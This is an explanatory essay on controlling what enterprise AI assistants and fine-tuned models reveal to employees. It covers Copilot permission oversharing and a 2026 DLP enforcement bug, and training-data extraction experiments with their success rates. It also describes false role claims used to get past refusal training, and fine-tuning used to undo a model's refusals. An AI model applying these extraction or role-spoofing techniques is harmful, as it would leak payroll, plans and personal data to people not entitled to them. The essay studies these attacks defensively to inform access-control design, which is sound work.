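Before AI assistants, a file with the wrong permissions was fairly safe as long as nobody knew it was there. Chen would have had to guess that a plan existed, find the right site and open one file after another. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023, its customers' permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and their security came from obscurity. In the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John,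 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity argues that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, whereas AI agents don't get frustrated or tired.

The difficulty of finding overshared files was never a dependable safeguard. Microsoft's Office Delve app was already bringing sensitive documents to users' attention before Copilot existed. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) attributes this to careless permissions, not Delve. That seems right, and it means that switching off an assistant leaves the files exposed. But connecting an assistant makes every overshared file easier to find at once, which leaves little time to catch the permission mistakes one by one.

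It is unclear how often this causes real leaks. John's article opens with a comedy sketch in which Copilot, asked to help with an employee's goals, consults a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and mentions that the employee's job ends in February. Bargury says there have been many cases of agents revealing material information to staff who should not have had access, but the article describes none of them. Bargury also has a commercial interest in the problem, since Zenity's business is policing agents.

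Many companies connect AI tools to internal data without fully checking permissions first. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey in which only 43 per cent of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a thorough permission review before deployment, while the rest had done a partial review or none. The survey was commissioned by Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365 permissions and so benefits if the problem looks large. According to Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026), the research firm Censuswide questioned 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with 500 or more employees between May and July 2026. The 43 per cent figure is rough because Poireault's article describes it once as a share of organisations with agents and once as a share of all respondents,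 only 76 per cent of whom had deployed or piloted an AI tool on Microsoft 365 data.

Syskit also found that 91 per cent were confident that AI would surface only content users are authorised to see, while 58 per cent admitted that confidential content was open to departments that should not see it. Both answers can be true, although Syskit presents this as misplaced confidence. An assistant that respects permissions will show confidential content to the wrong department if that department has permission to see it.

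In a survey by CoreView, another vendor, two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it would expose confidential data (reported in Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*).

### Permission to read and permission to process

Permissions determine who may open a file, but a company may also want to control what software does with it. Ana can read the payroll file, for instance, but may not want an AI system to summarise it. Microsoft 365 has two further controls for this, sensitivity labels and data loss prevention (DLP) rules.

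| Control | What it decides | Example for the restructuring plan |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who may open the file | Ana and Ben |
| Sensitivity label | How sensitive the file is | Confidential |
| DLP rule | What software may process, or where data may go | Copilot may not use Confidential files in its answers |

According to Microsoft, a label can encrypt a file and restrict its use as well as tag it. Microsoft also says that Copilot follows those restrictions and that new content Copilot generates from a labelled file inherits the label.

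A DLP rule for Copilot does not change permissions. If the plan is overshared, the rule can stop Copilot from summarising it for Chen, but Chen can still open it. According to Microsoft, the blocked file may also appear among the answer's citations. A citation to a file called "Leeds closure plan" would reveal the secret to Chen without any summary. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes a notice telling the user that Copilot left out some relevant content because of company policy. Like a query auditor's refusals, this notice can itself reveal information.

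According to Microsoft's documentation, the rules also don't cover emails sent before 1 January 2025, calendar invitations, or files stored outside SharePoint and OneDrive (Microsoft's storage for individual users' files). DLP can't scan files that users upload directly into a prompt.

### Preparing the files

The first step is to inventory every source the model will search. SharePoint can produce a report listing each site and the number of users who can access anything in it. Microsoft recommends dealing with unused sites early. An administrator can make an unused site read-only, so that people with access can still read its files, or archive it, so that neither ordinary users nor Copilot can access it. Archiving is safer if nobody needs the site, and it leaves fewer permissions to check.

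Next, the administrator looks for broad grants, such as company-wide groups and "Anyone" links. Microsoft's *Data access governance reports for SharePoint sites* (2026) describes snapshot reports, which show the permissions in force on a given day, and activity reports, which cover sharing in the last 28 days. The activity reports alone would miss a company-wide link created in 2019. Another snapshot lists every site a chosen person can reach, and is worth running for a few ordinary employees like Chen. The administrator can also reduce new mistakes by making the default sharing link work only for named people and by hiding "Everyone except external users" from the groups staff can choose.

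These reports can't show whether broad access is a mistake, because some files, such as the handbook, should be open to the whole company. The administrator therefore asks each site's owner to confirm the access or remove it. An owner who approves everything just to clear the request leaves the files as exposed as before. Many sites have no owner to ask, and Syskit found that more than nine in ten organisations had workspaces nobody owned. Microsoft recommends finding at least two owners for each site before starting the reviews.

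Repairing individual permissions keeps access for people who need it, but it is slow. Files normally inherit their folder's permissions, but a file can also have its own, and tightening the folder's permissions doesn't change those. If a site needs protection sooner, the administrator can use Restricted Access Control, which limits the whole site to one specified group. The restriction applies to people as well as Copilot, but it may lock out someone who legitimately needs access.

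The company then labels its sensitive files. Staff can do this by hand, a document library can apply a default label, or software can label files in which it detects sensitive information. A default label suits Dee's payroll folder, where every file is sensitive. Detection is better for mixed folders, although it will find card numbers more reliably than a restructuring plan, which may contain no recognisable pattern. Default labels also miss files that were already in the library and that nobody has edited since. Microsoft now offers a policy that labels these older files, but each organisation can have only one such policy, covering at most ten sites (Redmond, 2026, *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*).

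Some sites will still have unresolved permissions, and the company should keep these away from the model. If it knows which sites are risky, it can hide them individually with Restricted Content Discovery. If it doesn't, it can use Restricted SharePoint Search, which limits company-wide search and Copilot to an approved list of up to 100 sites. This list is not a complete block either, because users can still find their own files and ones they have recently used.

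Hiding a site is quick to set up, but Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that the change can take more than a week to reach search and Copilot if the site has over 500,000 items. The control can't hide OneDrive sites, and overusing it makes Copilot's answers less complete. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reports that Microsoft was closing a gap through which recently used files from hidden sites could still appear in Copilot. Hiding a site also leaves its permissions unchanged. Heil's *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn’t Stop Your Agents* (2026) reports from a small test that an agent with other ways to list files may reach a hidden one.

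Exclusion therefore works best as a temporary measure. Microsoft advises administrators to exclude risky sites, repair their permissions, and then lift the exclusions. A company whose assistant is already running should follow that order, because otherwise the files stay exposed while owners decide on permissions.

The company should then test the controls before connecting the model. Microsoft says DLP changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that two new kinds of rule took days, even though the administration portal reported synchronisation was complete. A simple test is to put an invented project name in a labelled file, ask Copilot about it from an ordinary employee's account, and see what it returns.

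Correcting permissions first matters even more for fine-tuning than for search. If a company connects a search system and then finds that a file's access list is wrong, it can correct the list and later searches can apply the correction, but this doesn't change a model that has already trained on the file.

### The Copilot Chat fault of early 2026

Even careful preparation depends on software that enforces the rules. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential despite DLP rules against it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that on 3 February, Microsoft's advisory CW1226324 attributed the problem to a "code issue" affecting emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.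 In the article's own test after that, Copilot was asked about a Confidential email on an invented "Project Bunny" and replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's reply that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". Microsoft also conceded that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience", which is to exclude protected content.

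If that account is accurate, Copilot summarised users' own sent messages and drafts for those same users, so it didn't show Ana's drafts to Chen. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, an AI-generated incident database entry that does not represent the OECD's official views, calls this unauthorised access to private emails. Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) more accurately calls it a failure of policy enforcement.

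Microsoft's reply does not settle whether the fault did any harm. Customers had set up the DLP rule to keep certain text out of an AI system, not to stop people reading their own emails, and the rule failed to do that. The data protection policies therefore do not seem to have "remained intact", unless Microsoft meant only that their settings had not changed. In its reply, Microsoft also did not say how long the fault had existed before customers noticed it. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails* adds that Microsoft had not stated how many organisations or people the fault affected. Microsoft described the emails as written by the user, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent threads presumably include other people's messages too.

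Microsoft could truthfully give the same reply about a much more damaging fault. Suppose a company uses a DLP rule to stop Copilot from using an overshared restructuring plan until someone fixes its permissions. If the rule failed, Copilot could summarise the plan for Chen, who is on the plan's access list, and Microsoft could still say that Chen had seen nothing without authorisation.

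## How one model trained on everything leaks, and what teaching it to refuse achieves

Suppose the four-person company corrects all its access lists and then fine-tunes one model on its five files. What Chen can learn about the contents of the payroll or the restructuring plan now depends on what training stored in the weights and how the model responds to questions.

### What fine-tuning stores

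Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that each next word of the training text becomes more probable. For a passage of words $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training reduces the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a word, given the words before it. The loss reaches zero only if the model predicts every word with certainty, and such a model could recite the passage.

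Suppose the restructuring plan contains the sentence "The Leeds office will close on 31 March". Each time the model trains on it, "31 March" becomes more likely to follow "The Leeds office will close on". Eventually the model may memorise the sentence verbatim, so that Chen can type the first part and receive the date. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) tests for this by giving the model the first half of each training text and trying to recover the second.

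A model might also complete a sentence correctly by guessing. The same paper discusses counterfactual memorisation, which allows for this by comparing models that trained on a text $x$ with models that did not:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'),x)\big].$$

Here $A(S)$ is the model trained on the documents $S$, and $M$ measures how well a model performs on $x$. The averages are over different choices of training documents and the randomness in training. A phrase that any model could complete scores about zero.

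A model can also disclose a fact without repeating the original text. Chen may learn from a model trained on the plan that the Leeds team is "winding down in the spring", even if those words aren't in the plan. Bhatt and colleagues stress this kind of leak and point out that companies need to protect much more than personal details, including internal policies, strategic plans and confidential messages within departments.

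A model can reveal a secret that no single document contains. Suppose a company trains a model on 2,000 sales contracts. No contract states that hospitals get 15 per cent off if they ask twice, but the model may infer this from the pattern across them and reveal it to a junior salesperson who isn't allowed to read the contracts. Leaving out any one contract would make almost no difference to the model, so counterfactual memorisation would be close to zero for each of them, even though the model had revealed the pricing policy.

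### How much people can extract

Most experiments measure verbatim memorisation, because it is easy to check whether a phone number in an answer is correct. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) summarises earlier research, which established that models reproduce duplicated passages much more often than unique ones and that memorisation increases with model size and prompt length.

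*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tested fine-tuning on emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. Two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, were fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. The training data contained 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 different emails containing a phone number, some repeated up to five times. The attacker then gave each model the text before a phone number and let it continue.

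Llama produced the exact number for 33.5 per cent of the emails that had appeared once and 73.6 per cent of those that had appeared five times. Qwen's rates were 44.8 and 94.4 per cent.

Noor and colleagues found much less extraction after a single appearance. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion weights, again with LoRA, and planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, 1 to 50 times each. The attacker knew the text that came before each address or number.

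Llama 3.2 1B leaked little at low repetition, but its extraction rate rose from 16.4 per cent at five copies to 64.4 per cent at ten and 94.7 per cent at twenty. Gemma 2 2B reached 88.1 per cent at ten copies, while Gemma 3 1B stayed near zero at ten and reached 61.7 per cent only at fifty.

Each level of repetition used different secrets, so the researchers reran the test on Gemma 2 2B with the same 50 secrets at every level. The extraction rate rose from zero at one copy to 36 per cent at five and 90 per cent at ten, so repetition itself caused the increase.

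Both experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, so the choice of model does not explain why their results for a single copy differ so much. The training settings may have contributed. Some Enron numbers may also have been easy to produce without memorising the email, since people repeat their office number in signatures and a number could occur elsewhere in the training data or earlier in the same message. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that capable models can copy text from the prompt whether or not they trained on it. A test therefore needs comparable text from outside the training data as a baseline, which the Enron rates do not subtract.

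*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) also tested extraction of Enron emails, but measured it before fine-tuning as well as after. It used LLaDA-8B, a larger model that fills gaps in a text instead of writing only from left to right. Before fine-tuning, the precision of all four extraction methods was near zero. After five passes through the emails, it was between 18 and 35 per cent, so most of what the attacks recovered seems to have come from fine-tuning.

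*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reached the more reassuring conclusion that LoRA fine-tuning is highly resistant to extraction, but its attack starts from an empty prompt and samples whatever the model produces. An outsider who knows nothing about the company might have to work this way, but Chen knows what the company's emails look like and whose salary to ask about. Tests that give the attacker some context are therefore more realistic for access control inside a company.

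An attacker also needs to know which answers are right, and in the Enron test the model's confidence was a good guide. Given one correct and one incorrect phone number picked at random, the model was more confident in the correct one about 91 per cent of the time. A company can make this harder by hiding the model's probabilities, but Chen could still ask several times and see which number keeps coming up.

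These experiments used small models, and a company might choose a much larger one. In tests on models with only their original training, the 2025 extraction paper recovered 19.8 per cent of its test passages from one with 125 million weights and 70.6 per cent from one with six billion. Those passages were fairly easy to extract, so the trend matters more than the exact rates. None of these tests would count a paraphrased closure date or a pricing pattern as a leak, so they don't measure how often such information leaks.

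### Removing duplicates and personal details

Before training, a company can deduplicate its documents, which removes repeated passages, and scrub them, which removes personal details such as names and phone numbers. Deduplication helps with exact repetition. In Gemma 2 2B, secrets leaked at a rate of 90 per cent when the training data contained ten copies, but did not leak at all when it contained one. The Enron results suggest, however, that a single copy is sometimes enough for a leak.

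Deduplication and scrubbing do not detect business secrets. Suppose forty emails mention the Leeds closure in different words, such as "the Leeds wind-down", "after we leave Yorkshire" or "once the lease is up". Deduplication removes matching sequences of words and scrubbing removes personal details, so both would leave these mentions in place. The company could delete every mention of Leeds, but the model would then have no information about the company's Leeds customers. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that such cleaning gives no formal guarantee and often cannot be applied to the structured information that companies need to protect.

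### Differential privacy when many files share a secret

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the distribution of outputs, and it does not require anyone to recognise the secret. The usual training method, DP-SGD, calculates the change to the model's weights from each training example and shrinks, or clips, any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds the changes together, along with random noise.

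Noor and colleagues tested DP-SGD with $\varepsilon = 5$ on their four models. None of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded, even for secrets with fifty copies. Asking ten times with random variation didn't help the attacker. Clipping without noise kept Llama's extraction rate near zero at ten copies, but the rate reached 100 per cent at fifty.

The protection made the models less useful. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 78.8 to 47.4 per cent, and Gemma 2's from 86.5 to 73.8 per cent. VaultGemma 1B's fell to 32.4 per cent, about the same as guessing among the three possible answers. The experiment used the same learning rate and training length for every method, so settings chosen for private training might reduce the drop in accuracy.

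The formal guarantee is also much weaker than it looks when many documents share a secret. Suppose the company trains with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which limits the effect of any one document to a factor of 1.65. Let $D_0$ be the full set of documents, $D_1$ the set without one of the forty emails about Leeds, and so on until $D_{40}$, which contains none of them. The guarantee applies at each step, so the factors multiply:

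$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in S] \le e^{0.5}\Pr[M(D_1)\in S] \le \dots \le e^{40 \times 0.5}\Pr[M(D_{40})\in S].$$

The bound for the group is therefore $\varepsilon = 20$, and $e^{20}$ is about 485 million. If a model trained without the emails would state the closing date with a probability of one in a billion, one trained with them could state it with a probability of up to 48.5 per cent and still satisfy the guarantee.

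DP-SGD makes this worse because it uses a slightly looser definition, which adds a small probability $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the inequality. For a group of $k$ records, the general rule is that this term grows to at most $k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta$. With forty emails and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the value Noor and colleagues used, this bound is more than 100,000. Probabilities never exceed 1, so the general rule guarantees nothing here. Analyzing the particular training run might give a tighter bound.

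These figures are upper limits on leakage, not predictions. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, the group bound for a secret with fifty copies was $\varepsilon = 250$, yet nobody extracted such a secret. The noise was evidently enough to stop the attacks they tried, but the guarantee does not rule out a better attack succeeding.

The company could set a stricter limit, but a bound of 1 for all forty emails would require $\varepsilon = 0.025$ for each document, and so far more noise. The company would also have to know roughly how many documents mention each secret. Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting such groups of documents makes the model perform too poorly to be worth deploying, which seems likely given how much accuracy the models lost at $\varepsilon = 5$.

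### Rules in the prompt

Since cleaning and noise don't fully prevent leaks, some researchers accept that the model will learn restricted facts and try to control which users can get them from it. The simplest way is to put instructions in the prompt. Software could add a note to Chen's question saying that the user is a salesperson and may not receive payroll information.

How well this works depends heavily on the model. *Permit* tested models on medical records, with and without rules in the prompt stating which fields a user could see. Without the rules, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B disclosed restricted information in about 97 per cent of tests. With them, Llama's leakage rate fell to 9.0 per cent, but Qwen's fell only to 42.2 per cent.

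Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on database questions in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. The models had to translate each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, or refuse if the user's role did not cover the data. The questions came from two public collections, Spider and BIRD, and the researchers added four roles to each database, ranging from full access to very little. A conventional program worked out the correct decision for each role and question.

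With only the rules in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 71 per cent of the forbidden Spider requests. Adding a few worked examples raised this to 83 per cent.

### Training a model to refuse by role

A company can fine-tune the model on examples of the rules instead of only describing them. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) used two invented organisations with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive supervised everyone directly, while the other had departments with their own managers. Each training example combined a role with a request and either an answer or a refusal. There were two training sets of 6,000 examples each. One was based on an existing collection of instructions, and the other on requests that GPT-4.1 mini wrote for each role.

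Some of the models only decided whether to grant a request. The most accurate of these was right 90.0 per cent of the time on the first kind of data, but still granted 18.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused. Accuracy can be high despite these errors because it also counts the requests that the model correctly granted.

Models that wrote the answers themselves did worse, granting 24 to 34 per cent of forbidden requests on the first kind of data and 30 to 50 per cent on the second. This test is the closest to the company's situation, because the researchers trained the same adapter on both the restricted answers and the refusals.

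Most of the mistakes involved requests from roles that existed in the organisation but lacked permission. On the first kind of data, the answer-writing models rejected only 66 to 76 per cent of these requests, compared with at least 97 per cent of requests from roles that did not exist. Chen has a real role, so a model of this kind might well answer Chen's question about the payroll.

Refusal training can also fail when the rules change. Klisura and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Spider, and it then refused 93 per cent of forbidden requests in a separate Spider test. On BIRD, which has larger databases and longer policies, it refused 81 per cent. Around 44 per cent of its refusals on BIRD were mistakes, because the user's role allowed access to the data. The model seems to have relied partly on how permissions looked in Spider instead of learning a method that works for any set of permissions.

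*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a less obvious signal of who is asking. The system splits less common words at random into two lists, one for authorised experts and one for everyone else. A small model rewrites each question without changing its meaning, strongly favouring words from the list that matches the user's login. The researchers then fine-tuned a larger model to answer questions that favour the experts' words and refuse restricted questions that favour the other list.

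On medical exam questions not used in training, GPT-4o with this signal refused every request from unauthorised users. With written instructions alone it refused 69.6 per cent, and after ordinary fine-tuning only 1 per cent. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini refused 63.8 per cent with the signal, so more than a third still succeeded.

GPT-4o also became stricter with authorised users and wrongly refused about 15 per cent of their requests on a legal test. The experiment covered only two kinds of user and only public medical and legal knowledge. Saha and colleagues present the method as an addition to existing security.

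Teaching a model to refuse, however well it learns, leaves the knowledge in its weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service to weaken its learned restrictions. The altered model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised in earlier training. In a company, anyone who can fine-tune the shared model might undo its refusals in the same way.

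Refusals can also reveal information, as they did with query auditing. If the model refuses to discuss the future of the Leeds office but will discuss Bristol's, Chen can infer that the Leeds office may be at risk.

### Checking the answer separately

A company can also have one model produce an answer and another check it before the user sees it. Klisura and colleagues tried this with SQL. The first model translated the question into a query without considering permissions, and the second compared the query with the user's policy.

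The separate check worked better than asking one model to do everything from instructions alone. On Spider, it raised the share of forbidden requests refused from 71 to 86 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 56 to 84 per cent for Mistral 7B. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini with the separate check refused 95 per cent of forbidden requests, but more than a fifth of its refusals blocked requests that the role allowed.

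Longer policies made the check less reliable. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the score on BIRD fell from 0.90 for short policies to 0.69 for long ones. The score combines missed and mistaken refusals, and 1 is perfect. The hardest requests were those that were only partly permitted, such as a query that joined an open table with a restricted one. Company questions are often like this. Chen might ask for a summary of next year's sales targets and the restructuring, but be allowed to see only the sales targets.

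For SQL, however, a company can do the checking with ordinary software instead of a language model. A query names the tables and columns it uses, so the database can apply the permissions exactly. The researchers' own program had already worked out every correct decision from those permissions. An answer in English doesn't list its sources, and no program can determine from the sentence "Leeds is winding down" whether it came from the restructuring plan, so any check on the text that a fine-tuned model writes is uncertain.

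### Changing what happens inside the model

As a model reads a question, each of its layers passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can change these numbers to alter the answer without retraining the model. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed that activations for the same question form separate clusters when the model receives different permissions.

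Their method first runs sample questions for each department and averages the activations in a few middle layers. The average $c_p$ for a permission $p$ is its anchor. When a user with that permission asks a question, the system measures how far the activations $h$ are from the anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, the system refuses. In between, it shifts the activations towards the user's anchor and away from the anchors of permissions the user lacks:

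$$\hat h = h + \alpha\,(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_{j \in P_{\text{unauth}}} (c_j - h).$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two shifts. If $\alpha$ is too high, the writing gets worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with seven to eight billion weights on 11,000 invented questions about five company departments. Their method had a violation rate of 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, compared with 1.8 to 3.3 per cent for putting rules in the prompt. It made answers 10 to 25 per cent slower than the basic prompt did.

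These violation rates probably make the method look safer than it is. The measure counts words that are restricted to other departments, so it could miss a paraphrase that avoids them. The researchers also left the models' weights unchanged and did not train them on restricted company files. They say the method may fail when permissions overlap or when an answer combines information from several departments.

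*Permit* changes the activations in a more limited way. It found that permissions affect them mainly along a small number of directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 13 out of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80 per cent of the variation. The method learns a matrix $R$ that picks out a small set of such directions, and a transformation $\psi_k$ for each permission $k$. It then replaces the activations $h$ with

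$$h + \alpha R^{\top}\big(\psi_k(Rh) - Rh\big).$$

The method changes only the part of the activations that lies along the chosen directions. In the medical test, the better of its two versions leaked no restricted information on Llama and leaked in 2.5 per cent of tests on Qwen. The other version leaked in 0.1 per cent of tests on Llama and 11.0 per cent on Qwen. The answers kept most of the information that users were entitled to.

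This test put the restricted record in the prompt with the question, so it measures whether a model can withhold something it has just read. It does not show what would happen if a payroll file were in the model's weights. If software can remove the restricted fields before the model sees them, doing so avoids the risk altogether.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, object that refusal training, output filters and activation steering all leave the underlying capability in the model, where some prompt may still reach it. They propose limiting the computation itself. Their method replaces a weight matrix with the product of two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses only the first $g$ columns of $B$ and the first $g$ rows of $A$:

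$$W(g) = B_g A_g.$$

A low $g$ restricts what the model can use, and raising $g$ restores it. The method could suppress chosen capabilities with limited damage to others. But a single value of $g$ can only set ordered levels of access, which don't suit Ben and Dee for the same reason that clearance levels didn't. The method also limits general capabilities and doesn't guarantee that a particular file has no effect at a particular level.

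### False claims of a role

If a model reads the user's role from text, the user can imitate that text. Almheiri and colleagues' software puts the role on a line before each request. Employees can't edit that line, but they can begin their own message by claiming the chief executive's authority, and a model may give this claim the same weight as the real role. The activation methods take the permission from the system, so the user's words can't change which setting applies, although they can still influence the answer.

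| Test | Control | False claims that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Almheiri and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Refusal training | 30% |
| The same model | Refusal training that included false claims | 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three models | Rules in the prompt | 28–31% |
| The same models | Activation anchors | 8–10% |
| *Permit*, Llama 3.1 8B | Rules in the prompt | 14% |
| The same model | *Permit*, better version | 1% |

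The tests used different questions and attacks, so methods are comparable only within a test. In each test, the more elaborate control blocked more false claims, but none blocked all of them. The attacks were mostly prepared prompts rather than attempts by a person who studies each refusal and tries something else.

### Whether enforcement has to be deterministic

Bhatt and colleagues argue that only deterministic access control, which gives the same correct decision every time, is good enough. Their rule for fine-tuned models, which follows from non-interference, is that only people allowed to read every sensitive document in the training data may use the model. They consider filters, noise and training methods useful but insufficient, since each leaves some chance of a leak.

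Even a small chance of success can matter because an employee like Chen can keep asking, and later refusals don't undo a leak of the payroll. Suppose each false claim has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. At a success rate of 9 per cent, the chance is about 61 per cent after only ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one wording may also refuse similar ones, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner.

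One argument for learned control, made by Zhang and colleagues, is that training a separate adapter for each set of permissions is expensive and becomes harder to maintain as roles multiply. *Permit* makes a similar argument about systems with many roles and several permission levels within each one. In its medical test, four roles with four levels each already made 16 combinations.

A model trained to control access can also give partial answers. Suppose everyone in a department is allowed to know that a project is over budget, but only its managers are allowed to know by how much. A rule that blocks the whole document would keep both facts from the rest of the staff. A model that adjusts its answer to the reader could tell them the project is over budget without revealing the amount.

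The claim that learned methods cope better with changing roles is only partly true. Almheiri and colleagues did not test adding or changing roles after training, and they expect this would normally require retraining the adapter. Zhang and colleagues' method needs only a new anchor from a set of labelled examples, which takes much less work, but somebody still has to supply the examples and recalculate the thresholds if they no longer fit. On a file server, by contrast, an administrator can remove Chen from a list, and Chen's next request fails.

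Few supporters of learned control recommend relying on it alone. *Permit* offers no formal guarantee and describes itself as strengthening existing access control. Klisura and colleagues also conclude that sensitive data needs an independent check. The two sides still disagree about which information a company can trust a model's learned behaviour to protect.

Bhatt and colleagues have the stronger case when the restricted information is something like a payroll file or an unannounced closure. Learned control did best in tests where the restricted facts were in the prompt or were never company secrets. In the test that did train restricted answers into a model, at least 24 per cent of forbidden requests succeeded. A company that accepts this risk would also struggle to show an auditor why a particular answer was safe.

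Teaching a model to refuse forbidden requests is more useful when another system enforces the permissions. Klisura and colleagues simulated a program that writes database queries and retries when one fails. Checking permissions first cut the number of model calls wasted on forbidden requests from 3,168 to 734, and the average response time from 4.4 seconds to 0.5. In such a system, the database still rejects any forbidden request the model lets through.

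## Training separate model parts for separate permissions

If the weights used to answer an employee's questions were never trained on the payroll, the company does not have to teach the model to keep the payroll from that employee. The company can fine-tune a model on fewer files and restrict who uses it, or it can train a separate part of a model for each set of permissions and use only the parts that match the user's permissions. With either approach, each model or part has less text to learn from.

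### The rule for one fine-tuned model

Bhatt and colleagues assume a model that has so far trained only on public data. If a company fine-tunes it on a set of sensitive documents $\tilde D$, their rule allows a user $u$ to use the result only if

$$u \in \ell(d) \quad \text{for every } d \in \tilde D,$$

where $\ell(d)$ is again the set of people on document $d$'s access list. One missing permission is enough to exclude someone. If Chen may read 9,999 of 10,000 training documents, Chen may not use the model.

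Conversely, if the company has already decided who should use the model, it may train the model only on documents that all of those people are allowed to read. When an answer will go to several people, all of them count as users.

A company that follows the rule has to choose between training a model on more documents and letting more employees use it. The extremes are a model trained only on the handbook, which all four employees can use, and a model trained on all five files, which only Ana can use. Training a separate model for every employee would avoid the trade-off, but Bhatt and colleagues consider this far too expensive for any company.

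### Blocks in the permission table

Choosing the documents and the users together means finding a block in the permission table, which is a set of people and a set of files where every person may read every file. The block's rows and columns don't have to be next to each other. If you draw a line from each person to each file that person may read, everyone in the block has a line to every file in it, which in graph theory is a biclique. A model trained on only the block's files and used by only its people satisfies the rule.

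The four-person company has five blocks that cannot grow without taking in a "no":

| People | Files | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chen | d1, d2, d3 | 9 |
| Ana, Ben | d1, d2, d3, d4 | 8 |
| Ana | all five | 5 |
| Ana, Ben, Chen, Dee | d1 | 4 |
| Ana, Dee | d1, d5 | 4 |

One way to choose is to take the block with the most permitted pairs. Here that is the first block, which has nine pairs (three people and three files). Adding the restructuring plan would exclude Chen and reduce the total to eight pairs.

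Counting pairs is only a rough guide because it treats every file and every person as equally important. If the plan counts as much as two ordinary files, the block for Ana and Ben scores 2 × 5 = 10, more than the other block. Bhatt and colleagues suggest such weights as an extension. Weights would also help when an entry on an access list is a whole department, since without them a department of 500 counts the same as Ana.

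If an administrator has already named the users, software only needs to go through the files once and keep those that all the users may read. Otherwise, it has to search for the largest block, which is much harder. The problem is NP-complete, and the number of possible groups grows from 15 for four people to more than a trillion for 40. Exact searches save time by skipping groups that can't beat the best block found so far, but they are still slow when most people can read most files. Bhatt and colleagues describe such broad access as common in companies.

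### The shortcut behind Copilot Tuning

Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that tries only groups that already appear on an access list:

1. Take one distinct access list and treat the people on it as a candidate group.
2. Find every document that the whole group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard the result if it has too few people or documents, and otherwise multiply the two numbers.

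The software repeats this for each distinct access list and keeps the block with the highest product. The four-person company has four such lists. Starting from the price list's access list, which includes Ana, Ben and Chen, the software finds d1, d2 and d3, for a product of nine. The plan's access list leads to the block of eight, and those for the handbook and the payroll lead to blocks of four. The software therefore picks the block of nine, unless the administrator has asked for at least four documents.

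The shortcut can miss the best block. Suppose Ana and Ben work on three projects, each with one file and a different third colleague. Ana and Ben can both read all three files, which makes a block of six pairs. But the three people on each access list have only one file in common, so the software never finds a block larger than three pairs.

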